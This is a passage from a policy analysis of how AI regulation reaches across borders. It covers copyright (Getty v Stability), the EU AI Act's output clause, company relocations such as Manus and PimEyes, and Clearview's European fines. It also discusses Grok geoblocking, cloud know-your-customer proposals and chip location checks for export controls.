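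Even a complete victory for Getty would not stop people in the United Kingdom from using Stable Diffusion through an online service hosted abroad. Smith found that downloading the model to a computer in the United Kingdom counts as importing it, and that there may have been millions of such downloads. But people could also use the model through Stability's DreamStudio service, which ran on servers abroad. No copy of the model reached those users, so Smith held that "there could never be any act of secondary infringement" through the service.

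| How the developer offers the model | Under Smith's ruling | If Getty wins on the import rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trains in the UK | Owners can sue over the training copies | No change |
| Trains abroad and offers the weights for download in the UK | No claim unless the weights have contained a copy | Owners can sue if the developer knew or had reason to know |
| Trains abroad and runs the model on servers abroad | No claim over training or importing | No change |

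A win for Getty could therefore encourage developers to keep their weights on foreign servers, which would penalise open models more than closed ones.

University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that companies can avoid UK copyright law by training abroad. That is right about training, but what a model produces for British users can still infringe rights in the UK. Getty dropped its copyright claim over Stable Diffusion's images because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them, which gave Getty most of what it wanted. Mrs Justice Smith found that some images bearing Getty's watermark had infringed its trade marks. A developer that trains in the United States must also comply with American copyright law, under which Getty has sued Stability too.

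The judgment contains no finding that Stability trained abroad to avoid British law. It may have done so because Amazon had the chips there. TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a commentary on the case, attributes the choice to British law. Britain has only a narrow copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. The commentary suggests that a wider exception would bring training to Britain, where copyright owners could sue. However, an exception wide enough to attract developers would probably also make much of their copying lawful.

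### Copyright duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union has tried to address foreign training by setting a condition for selling a model in Europe. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, they must identify and respect opt-outs, the notices by which owners refuse to let others mine their works. According to the act's preamble, this applies wherever the training took place, so that no company gains an advantage in Europe from weaker copyright standards elsewhere. Providers must also publish a summary of their training data. Both duties apply to open and closed models.

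Under this approach, having its computers abroad would not by itself have exempted Stability from European rules. The rules would also cover a hosted model if the company offered it in the EU.

However, the duty requires only a policy, not a licence for each work, and the European Commission enforces it, so a photographer gets no new right to claim damages for copying in Virginia. Lawyers also disagree about what complying with EU copyright law means for copying done outside the EU. A company could argue that EU copyright law never applied to its American training run, so a policy of obeying that law required nothing of it there. The preamble supports the opposite reading, but a preamble guides the interpretation of an EU law and does not create duties of its own.

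A company can also keep a model out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld new image-processing models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. The licence didn't allow Europeans to use those models, but the weights were public elsewhere, so a European willing to break the licence could still find a copy.

### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, was a Chinese start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In mid-2025, a few months after launching Manus, it laid off staff in China and presented itself as a Singapore company, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

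Manus's move is well documented, but the evidence for its motive is weaker. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reports that moving let Manus get around US limits on investment in Chinese AI firms. It also reports that Manus had raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American investment firm, before it moved. The move therefore cannot explain how Benchmark was able to invest, though it could have made later American investment or a sale easier.

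Relocating would not necessarily have taken Manus outside the US investment rules, which also cover companies at least half owned by Chinese citizens, wherever they are based. Manus also had commercial reasons to leave China. It relied partly on Claude, which Anthropic does not offer there.

Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. In January, Chinese officials began examining whether the sale complied with China's rules on foreign investment and technology, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Regulators summoned the founders and reportedly barred them from leaving the country, according to The Independent's *Meta's $2bn deal to buy AI startup Manus is blocked by China* (2026).

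On 27 April 2026, China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and told the parties to withdraw from it. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) quotes the decision, which was one sentence long. The law firm O'Melveny (2026) noted that the sale had closed four months earlier and Meta had already integrated Manus into its business.

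Meta complied. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems, and Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). In August Manus told some users that it would delete any data they had created since the sale. By September it was independent again under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

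China could enforce its order because the founders were in the country, wherever the company was registered. Meta also had something to lose, since it earned about $18 billion from China in 2024, mostly from companies there that advertise to customers abroad. A start-up whose founders had all settled outside China, and whose buyer did no business there, might have kept its deal.

The case makes moving to Singapore less attractive to other Chinese founders. The move may still help them escape some American restrictions, but they can no longer assume that Beijing will treat the company as foreign when an American buyer wants it. Founders who plan to sell their companies abroad now have a reason to leave before they develop anything that Beijing would want to keep.

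### PimEyes changes its registered home

PimEyes is a face search engine open to anyone. A user uploads a photograph and gets links to other pictures of what appears to be the same person. A subscription has cost about $30 a month. Two Polish developers started it in Wrocław in 2017. The business moved its registration to the Seychelles around 2020 and has since been based in places including Belize and Dubai. Giorgi Gobronidze, an academic in Georgia, took it over in 2021.

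Those moves took PimEyes out of the European Union, where data protection law treats face data as especially sensitive. That law can also apply to foreign companies that monitor people in the EU, so PimEyes may still be subject to it. But a regulator that wants to question or fine the company must first identify the responsible company and its country, then get someone there to cooperate. The website has stayed open to European users.

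Avoiding regulators is a plausible reason for the changes of address, but the addresses alone do not prove it. The business also changed owners, and companies sometimes register in places like the Seychelles for tax and privacy reasons.

PimEyes could move more easily than Manus. It needs a website, servers and a way to take payments, whereas Manus needed American investors, skilled engineers and eventually a buyer. Also, no government has treated PimEyes as a national asset worth keeping.

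### Threats to leave

AI companies have threatened to leave a jurisdiction more often than they have left one. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then a draft. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, and within months OpenAI had announced an office in Dublin. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California safety bill, partly by warning that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so that warning was not tested.

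California passed a narrower safety law, SB 53, in September 2025. That month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving the state because of opposition to the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. OpenAI and Anthropic are still headquartered in San Francisco.

A company can easily threaten to relocate, and the threat may weaken a bill before it passes, so it is poor evidence of what the company will do. Moving is expensive and often achieves nothing, because laws like the AI Act apply to any company that sells in the market, wherever it is based. If OpenAI moved from San Francisco to Texas, it would still have to follow California's rules on products sold to Californians.

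The public record could still understate how much regulation affects where companies go. A founder who starts a company elsewhere because of a strict law never has to relocate it, and a large company can open a new laboratory abroad without announcing why. Manus and PimEyes show that AI companies can move, but they are only two cases and neither company's motive is certain, so they do not show that strict rules usually make companies leave.

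## Laws that apply to foreign providers

The European Union's AI Act applies to a company in Texas or Singapore if it sells an AI system in Europe, or if people in Europe use what the system produces. A company therefore cannot escape the Act just by moving its servers or headquarters, though enforcement depends largely on whether the company needs anything from Europe.

### Three ways to come under the AI Act

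The act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or have one developed and market it under their own name, from deployers, who use a system in their work. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* gives the current text on scope, which covers three main groups:

- providers, wherever they are based, who put an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market
- deployers based in the EU
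- providers and deployers based elsewhere, "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

The EU AI Act applies to foreign providers that sell in Europe, much as product safety law requires a Chinese toy maker to meet European standards to sell toys there. The Act's output clause, which covers foreign companies whose AI systems produce output used in the EU, is new. Bartylla points out in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It* that this clause covers AI systems but not general-purpose models. A developer that keeps a model off the European market therefore doesn't come under the EU's rules for models just because text written with it reaches Europe.

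*Recital 22*, in the act's preamble, explains the reason for the clause with the example of a European company that hires a contractor abroad for work involving a high-risk AI system. The contractor runs data lawfully sent from Europe through the system and returns the results, but nobody sells or uses the system in the EU. Lawmakers extended the act to foreign providers and deployers to prevent this "circumvention".

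### Job applications scored abroad

Suppose a hotel chain in Dublin sends 5,000 applications for jobs in Ireland to a recruitment firm in Manila. The firm scores each one with software from a developer in Toronto and sends back the 50 with the highest scores. Neither foreign company sells AI in the EU.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat scoring and ranking job applicants as a high-risk use. Once the rules for such uses apply, the duties would fall as follows:

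- The Toronto developer is the provider. It must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and assess whether it meets the act's requirements.
- The Manila firm is a deployer. It must follow the developer's instructions, have competent people oversee the scoring, keep logs and tell applicants that it uses the system.
- The Dublin hotel chain may or may not be a deployer, depending on how much it decides.

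The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) discuss that last point, though they concern a different part of the act. A deployer is whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used, even without technical control over it. A company that commissions an advertisement but has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. By analogy, a hotel chain that orders AI scoring and chooses the criteria probably has a deployer's duties, while one that requests a shortlist without asking how it is made probably has none.

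This gives employers a reason not to ask. It also means the company an Irish regulator can most easily reach might have no duties under the AI Act. The chain would still have to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which makes it responsible for how contractors handle applicants' data on its behalf.

The developer's duties depend on what it intended the software for. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), regulators should judge that intent from the instructions, marketing and technical documents together. A line in the terms of service that excludes recruitment won't help if the company's advertisements show recruiters using the product. If the Toronto company instead sells a text tool that is clearly not for recruitment, the Manila firm can take on the provider's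 duties by turning it into an applicant scorer.

### Whose intention counts?

The recital covers output "intended to be used in the Union", but the article covers any output that "is used" there. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope Part 2* (2024) found the same mismatch in an earlier text and considered it material.

If the Toronto developer did not know that the Manila firm had European clients, the article's wording would still bring the developer under the act as soon as the hotel chain used the first score. The recital's wording might not, but the developer could not safely rely on it because the recital is only part of the preamble.

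Bartylla explains that the European Parliament put the intention requirement in the binding text, and negotiators later moved it to the preamble. He argues that the intention must be the deployer's, since providers generally don't care where output ends up. In his view, it should be enough that the deployer knows it is using the output in the EU. The Manila firm plainly meets that test. On this reading, the word "intended" protects very few deployers, and a developer can become liable because of what its customer knows.

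The Commission's transparency guidelines are more lenient toward providers. Incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use in the EU should not by itself bind a foreign provider that doesn't offer its system there. A foreign deployer has duties if it foresees that people in the EU will use the output, as when it posts a deepfake on the open internet. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle when foreign providers and deployers are covered.

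The clause is harder to apply when no contractor is involved. If a New York company uses AI at its headquarters to screen applicants for a job in Paris, it could argue that it uses the scores in New York. Bartylla would treat the output as used in the EU if other EU law on similar risks, such as data protection or anti-discrimination law, already covers the activity. For systems that control physical equipment, he would look at where the equipment is, and in the few remaining cases, at where the affected person is. His test would make the clause more predictable, but it is one scholar's proposal.

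### Foreign police and intelligence services

A French detective who asks an American police force to run a face search raises the same issue as the Austin detective who emailed the Leander police. The EU AI Act would ordinarily apply to the American force because it deploys an AI system whose output is used in the EU. Article 2(4) exempts foreign public authorities that act under international cooperation or agreements on law enforcement, provided their country has adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. Without the exemption, foreign police would have to meet European AI rules before sharing a lead, and many would probably stop sharing.

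The exemption protects only the sender. Under recital 22, European authorities that receive such output "remain accountable" for using it in line with EU law. However, the recital adds no new restriction on what they may receive, so the limits come from other laws, mainly data protection law. In 2021, Sweden's data protection authority relied on that law to fine the country's police for using Clearview.

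The requirement of adequate safeguards is also loose. The recital leaves the assessment to the bodies that supervise police use of AI, and supervisors in different countries could judge the same foreign force differently. The exemption may extend to "entities entrusted" by a foreign government with specific tasks, which could include a private face search company working for its police. Article 2(3) separately excludes output used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European intelligence service can therefore buy an analysis from a foreign company without bringing that company under the act.

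### What applies in December 2026

The duties in the Dublin example do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were late, according to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* stresses that the bans and the duties for general-purpose models stayed in force.

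| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Original bans, including one on building face databases by untargeted scraping | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| Two new bans, and machine-readable marking by generators already on the market | 2 December 2026 |
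| High-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

For another year, the hotel chain gains nothing under the AI Act by sending applications to Manila, because it could also score them in Dublin without meeting the high-risk duties. Software that infers applicants' emotions from video interviews is an exception, because the act already bans emotion inference in the workplace, and the Commission interprets "workplace" broadly enough to include recruitment.

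### Clearview AI and the European fines

Clearview is the clearest test of whether European regulators can enforce their rules against a company that does no business in Europe. Its database includes the faces of many Europeans, and data protection authorities have repeatedly fined it under the GDPR and the UK GDPR.

| Country | Fine |
|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million (2022) |
| Greece | €20 million (2022) |
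| France | €20 million (2022), plus €5.2 million for ignoring the first order (2023) |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million (2022) |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million (2024) |

The four EU countries' fines total €95.7 million. The privacy group noyb said in October 2025 that Clearview had ignored the EU authorities, and none of them had announced receiving a payment by then. Clearview did not object to the Dutch fine, so it lost the right to appeal.

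EU regulators have difficulty collecting fines from Clearview because it has no office in the EU to search and no known assets there to seize. American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties, and most states' laws on recognising foreign money judgments exclude fines. Clearview has changed its conduct when sued in the United States. In 2022 it settled an Illinois lawsuit by agreeing to stop selling access to its face database to most private businesses nationwide.

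Clearview fought its fine only in Britain. A tribunal cancelled the fine in October 2023 because Clearview's only customers were police and security agencies outside the UK and the EU, and those agencies' contractors (DLA Piper, *ICO v Clearview*, 2025). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, appealed and won on three of its four grounds (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025).

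The GDPR excludes activities outside the scope of EU law. In *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), Clearview argued that this exclusion covered its work because its customers were carrying out core functions of foreign states, which other countries should respect. According to the Upper Tribunal's summary of the case, the judges held that the exclusion covers only activities that EU member states have reserved for themselves, and does not extend to a private company selling to a foreign police force.

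The GDPR applies to a foreign company if its data processing is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in Europe. Judges have read both "monitoring" and "related to" broadly. Collecting and sorting images automatically can count as monitoring even if no human watches anyone. The GDPR also applies if the company's processing relates to monitoring by someone else, such as a customer's detectives.

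The GDPR's monitoring test fits Clearview better than the AI Act's output clause does. If police in Ohio use Clearview to identify a Dutch tourist and never send the result to Europe, nobody uses the output in the EU, so the AI Act's ban on scraped face databases seems not to apply. The GDPR still can, because it covers the monitoring of people while they are in Europe.

The ruling sent the case back to the first tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law and whether the fine should stand, according to RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection law* (2026). On 19 December 2025, more than three years after the fine, Clearview got permission to take the question of jurisdiction to the Court of Appeal, according to Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026). Slaughter and May's *London calling* says it is unsurprising that the ICO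 has settled other recent cases to avoid such expensive appeals.

When the Dutch authority announced its fine against Clearview in September 2024, its chairman said it would also investigate whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025 the campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. A personal penalty could be more effective than a company fine, since a director may want to visit Europe or own property there. But directors face little risk while they stay in the United States, unlike the founders of Manus, whom China could stop from leaving the country.

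The fines may still have helped keep Clearview out of the European market, but its database includes Europeans. Its chief executive at the time of the French fine said the company could not tell from a photograph whether someone lived in France, and so could not delete French residents' data.

### Companies that want the European market

OpenAI, by contrast, responded to Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT by changing its privacy notices and controls so that the service could return to Italy. OpenAI wanted paying customers there, and the regulator could withhold access to them.

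The AI Act uses the same leverage. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and require a provider to restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the EU. If the provider refuses or breaks its other duties, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce the Act's bans on certain practices, for which the maximum fine is 7 percent of turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher, according to White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025).

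The European Commission cannot switch off a server in California, but a provider with European subscribers, cloud partners and staff will usually obey it, because the provider would lose more by leaving the European market than by complying.

The Toronto and Manila companies have less at stake. Neither sells AI in the EU, and they might have no assets there. Foreign providers must appoint a representative in the EU before they offer a high-risk system on its market, but a provider covered only by the output clause makes no such offer, so it seems not to need one. An Irish regulator would then have nobody local to contact except the hotel chain. The act is therefore hardest to enforce against the companies that only the output clause covers. The clause would work better if lawmakers also made European clients check how their contractors use AI, since those clients can refuse to buy from a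 contractor that breaks the rules.

### Grok and the limits of geoblocking

A provider that wants to operate in a country but dislikes its rules can offer a different service there. X did this in January 2026, after users made sexualised images of real people, including children, with Grok, the chatbot built into its social network.

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January. A week later, it opened a formal investigation under a law that allows fines of up to £18 million or 10 percent of global revenue (Ofcom, 2026). Elon Musk, who controls X, called British threats to ban the service "any excuse for censorship", according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*.

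On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation ‘remains ongoing’ as X claims to have restricted Grok use* reports that this restriction applied to users worldwide. X also stopped people from generating new images of that kind, but only where such images are illegal.

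The worldwide restriction shows that pressure from a few governments can change a product for everyone. The second restriction uses geoblocking, which lets X obey British law without applying it to users in other countries. This addresses much of the complaint that one country is imposing its rules on the rest of the world.

X's block on sexualised images protects people poorly because it depends on where the user is, while the harm falls on the person in the picture. Someone in a country with no such law could still generate a sexualised image of a woman in Leeds and send it to her colleagues. A user in Britain could get around the block with a VPN, as many Italians seem to have tried to do during the ChatGPT ban. X also has to decide for itself where the images are illegal. Its statement, quoted in Newswav's *Elon Musk's X restricts Grok photo editing amid concerns*, covers Grok within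 X but does not mention the separate Grok app.

Ofcom welcomed the measures but kept its investigation open. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* concludes that the measures reduced the risk of future breaches. A geoblock cannot undo earlier breaches. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) later opened its own investigation.

The EU has since banned AI practices involving the generation of non-consensual intimate material (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The ban starts on 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). Under the ban, a provider that blocks such images only where they are illegal must block them throughout the EU. The output clause could also apply when someone makes an image abroad for use in Europe. Any duty would fall on the provider, because private users are not deployers under the act.

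### Objections and replies

Bartylla mainly objects that the output clause holds providers responsible for something they did not do. The Toronto developer may have sold its software only in Asia, yet a customer's choice of client can bring the developer under European law. Bartylla would excuse a provider that has taken all reasonable steps to keep its output out of the EU. This limit is sensible, and geoblocking would be good evidence of such steps. The Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, makes a related complaint about the act's copyright duties, according to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025).

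Supporters can reply that the applicants are in Ireland and would be harmed there, and that this is a stronger connection than the American technology in a chip, which is the basis for US control over data centres in Malaysia. But any government can make the same argument. If the EU may regulate a Canadian company because its output reaches Dublin, Russia could claim power over a European chatbot because its answers about the war in Ukraine reach Moscow. The two cases differ in the content of the law, but international law has no agreed way to rank effects in one country above effects in another.

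A company can also face contradictory legal requirements. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case. European law, however, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. The court ended the requirement that autumn. Such direct contradictions are less common than rules that merely differ. When rules differ, a company can often follow the stricter one everywhere or run separate versions for separate countries, though developers of open-weight models lose the second option once people have downloaded copies.

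Some providers will leave Europe because complying would cost more than they earn there. To use invented figures, a foreign developer that earns €60,000 a year from European clients and would have to spend €100,000 a year to comply will stop serving Europe even if its product is safe, while OpenAI could easily absorb the same cost. Strict rules can therefore leave Europeans with fewer small suppliers and more dependent on large ones. Supporters answer that it is no loss when a provider leaves because it cannot make its system safe enough. That is fair, but a regulator may be unable to tell whether a provider left for that reason or because of the expense, and a provider that has left has less reason to cooperate with the next investigation.

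## Identity checks, reporting and chip location checks

US officials often cannot see who rents chips in a foreign data centre, but the company that owns the chips can, because it has a contract with the customer, sends the bills and records every hour of use. Chip sellers and model providers keep similar records. Only a few companies operate at the largest scale, so researchers and US officials have proposed making those companies check their customers and report some of them. Banks already do this through know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is, and who owns that customer, before or during service.

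### What a cloud provider would ask

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that cloud computing providers check the identity of their largest customers. The checks would begin when a customer's total computing use passed a threshold, which Egan and Heim suggested setting near the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Providers would not need to look at customers' data, because they already count chip-hours for billing.

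Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour, so a customer reaches the threshold after about 2.8 million chip-hours. With 2,000 H100s, that takes 58 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent, which would come after about 29 and 46 days. A customer that had not passed the checks by day 58 would lose access.

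The US rule of November 2026 instead limits how much computing power a data centre provides at any one time, so a customer that stays under that limit could still cross a cumulative threshold like this one within months.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a much broader scheme, mainly to stop foreign hackers from using rented American servers to hide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have covered American companies that sell infrastructure as a service, and their free trials.

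| | Egan and Heim, 2023 | Proposed US rule, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Those above a high computing threshold | All give their details, but the provider verifies only foreign ones |
| Details of the customer | Incorporation papers, registered office, directors, tax number, purpose of the work | Name, address, source of payment, email, telephone, network addresses |
| Owners to identify | Anyone with at least 25 percent or substantial control | The same |
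| How to verify | Check government registries | Any method that supports a "reasonable belief" about identity |
| Reports to the government | Customers that fit a high-risk profile | Foreigners' training runs for large models that could aid cyberattacks |
| Records | Decisions to give or refuse access | Identity records, for two years after the account closes or was last used |

The proposal would also have barred American providers from working with foreign resellers that did not run their own identity checks. A provider would have had to drop a reseller within 30 days of receiving evidence that it was not running these checks. Each year, the provider would also have had to tell the department how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer.

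The Commerce Department has not put the rule into force. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, still lists it as a proposal. The reports on training runs and the duties for resellers were based on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the basic identity checks are based on an order Trump signed in January 2021.

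Many rentals could have continued even if the rule had taken effect. It did not count foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies as American providers. More importantly, a Chinese company that gave its true name could usually have kept renting, because an identity check blocks a customer only if another rule requires the provider to refuse them. Section 744.24, which includes a duty of due diligence, is now such a rule for large leases, and Anthropic's ownership limits serve the same purpose for its models.

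### The condition on H200 sales to China

The export rules have included a customer check since January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the seller to describe how the Chinese buyer will check its own customers, so that military users and companies on the Entity List cannot use the chips remotely. If the buyer plans to rent the chips out, the seller must also list the intended remote customers located in, or with an ultimate parent in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

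For most of 2026, BIS received a list of tenants when a cloud company in Shenzhen bought H200s, but not when a Malaysian company bought the more powerful Blackwells.

The condition also depends on a Chinese company to keep out its own country's military. BIS says it will routinely confirm what sellers certify, but its officials need China's consent to inspect a data centre there. Sellers have little reason to question buyers closely about military access, since the answers could stop the sale.

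Another clause bars the data centre and its tenants from passing on model weights trained on the chips to anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, the clause would stop a Chinese developer from publishing an open-weight model it had trained on licensed H200s.

### A shell company with a nominee owner

Suppose a company in Beijing wants to rent 2,000 Blackwell chips in Japan without revealing its identity. An acquaintance in Singapore sets up another company, holds all its shares and serves as its only director, but has privately agreed to follow the Beijing company's instructions. He is a nominee, someone who owns a company on paper for somebody else.

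The Japanese provider asks for everything in the table above. The incorporation papers are genuine, the passport belongs to the man who presents it, and Singapore's registry confirms that he owns the company. He is not on any sanctions list. The only false statement is that nobody else controls the company, and the private agreement that would disprove it is not in any registry.

The 25 percent threshold has a similar weakness. If five people each hold 20 percent on behalf of the same company, none of them counts as an owner by shareholding. The "substantial control" test should catch whoever directs them, but only if the provider finds out that person exists.

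Egan and Heim list several warning signs that may expose the company, including money from an unclear source, network addresses in a country of concern and large transfers of data to or from that country. An order for 2,000 chips from a new company with one employee and no product is also suspicious. None of these signs is proof, since an honest Singapore business with customers in China will also exchange data with China.

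Egan and Heim think so few customers need this much computing that government staff could investigate them and carry out spot checks. That is realistic for a customer leasing 2,000 chips, but much less so for the thousands of smaller customers who might each rent 200.

### What banking shows about identity checks

Banks have the longest experience with these duties. American regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000, according to Egan and Heim. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so people broke large sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring that Congress later made a crime. Customers could use the same tactic to stay below a chip limit by splitting a lease among several data centres.

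The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested identity checks for *Global Shell Games* (2012). They posed as customers, some of them obviously suspicious, and sent more than 7,400 emails to company-formation firms in 182 countries. International standards require such firms to identify the people they work for, but in 48 percent of replies the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent it did not ask for any. Firms in tax havens complied more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. The study tested firms that create shell companies, not banks, but a cloud provider would often rely on the papers those firms produce.

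The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze probably only around 0.2 percent of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. That figure doesn't count any crime that identity checks and reporting deter, and nobody has measured that deterrence well.

The checks are expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide complying with financial crime rules in 2022. They expect their own scheme to cost far less because it would involve only a handful of large providers and few customers. The 2024 proposal was closer to banking because it would have applied to every account.

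Egan and Heim also hoped that a new US register of company owners, due to open in January 2024, would make shell companies easier to spot. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners, so the register does not help identify shell companies formed there.

### How signal delay locates a chip

Location checks are a way to look for smuggled chips. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by ASF and GeoComply, says smugglers rely on sellers being unable to compare the stated destination of chips with where they end up. GeoComply sells location checks.

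Timing a signal offers a way to make that comparison. It works in three steps:

1. A landmark server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the exchange took.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so

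maximum distance = 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2)

A round trip of 2 milliseconds leaves 1 millisecond for each direction, which places the chip within about 200 kilometres of the server.

The true distance is usually shorter because cables bend, network equipment delays data, and the chip needs time to sign its answer. If signing takes 1 millisecond, the chip appears 100 kilometres further away than it is. An owner can make the chip look more distant by slowing the answer, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light.

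A fast answer is strong evidence that a chip is near the server, but a slow answer is only weak evidence that it is far away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there needs at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A chip that answers in 2 milliseconds cannot be in Shenzhen. A chip that answers in 30 milliseconds could be in Shenzhen, or it could be in Singapore on a congested network. The verifier therefore needs landmarks close to where the chips are supposed to be.

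Near a border, even a fast reply may not show which country a chip is in. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a 2-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi does not prove that the chip is in Vietnam. Radio signals through air also travel faster than signals in fibre, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A cautious verifier would use that speed, which widens the circle to a radius of 300 kilometres.

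Tampering is a more serious threat to location checks than the physics of timing a signal. If someone extracts the chip's secret key, another device near the landmark can answer for the chip while it runs in China. Someone who takes over the landmark server could falsify the timing, and altered software on the chip might stop it from answering. An owner can also disconnect the chip. A missing answer would be suspicious, but honest owners also disconnect chips for repairs or secret work, so an inspector would still have to visit.

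### Location and the identity of the user

A chip in Johor sends the same response to a landmark server whether its user is a Malaysian hospital or ByteDance. A location check can therefore detect that a chip has been moved to another country, but identifying its user requires a customer check.

| What happens to a chip sold to a data centre in Johor | Location check | Customer check |
|---|---|---|
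| Someone smuggles it to Shenzhen | Should raise an alarm, unless someone has extracted the key | Probably misses it |
| The owner openly leases it to a Beijing company | Finds nothing wrong | Identifies the customer |
| The owner leases it to a front for a Beijing company | Finds nothing wrong | May miss it |

Nvidia's staff did not see most of the Blackwell chips imported by Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Working location checks could have established whether those chips were in South-East Asia, but would not have revealed Alibaba's use of the others.

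### Nvidia and the Chip Security Act

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could estimate a chip's location, partly by timing its communication with Nvidia's servers. The software could help owners keep track of their own chips, but installing it was optional, and a smuggler has no reason to do so.

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require some form of check on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, which made the bill seem more urgent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

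Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that inspections of data centres or statements from companies could also satisfy the bill, in place of signal timing. The Commerce Department would choose the method. Company statements are the cheapest option and the weakest, since a smuggler could sign a false one.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's text calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require surprise ones. An owner who knows the date can arrange what the inspector will see. Rehman also criticises the deadline, which gives the department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement. Chips that leave the country during that year might never have the mechanism.

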